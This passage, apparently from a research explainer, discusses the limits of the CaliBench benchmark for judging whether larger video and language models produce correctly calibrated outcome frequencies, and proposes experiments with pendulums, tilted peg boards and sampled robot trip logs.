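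CaliBench can't isolate the effect of model size, because its six models also differ in data, design and settings. Researchers would need models of several sizes trained on the same data in the same way, and would have to test each before and after any later training. They would also need test scenes whose odds the models can't have memorized. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that simulating a double pendulum from other starting positions could provide scenes with deliberately skewed odds. Peg boards with a known tilt could also be used, and changing the tilt would test whether the models' frequencies respond correctly to an action.

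The main obstacle for video is the number of samples required. Detecting a 5-point error in one left-or-right scene would take about 780 videos, nearly half of the 1,728 that Sadeghi and colleagues generated for their whole benchmark. Sampling from a language model takes less compute, so researchers could start there. They could describe the corridor, include the robot's log of 100 trips in the prompt, and sample the result of the next trip 780 times for each time of day. Changing the log would then show whether the sampled frequencies change to match it or stay near the same value.

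Making models larger would be enough to correct their frequencies only if their errors on unfamiliar odds shrank towards the level expected from chance, at the settings engineers use in practice. An improvement confined to fair dice and roulette wheels would more likely reflect better recall of textbook odds. An improvement that appeared only at low guidance, or only before later training, would mean that larger models learn the right frequencies but that stronger guidance or later training then distorts them. Engineers should then correct those steps before building a larger model.
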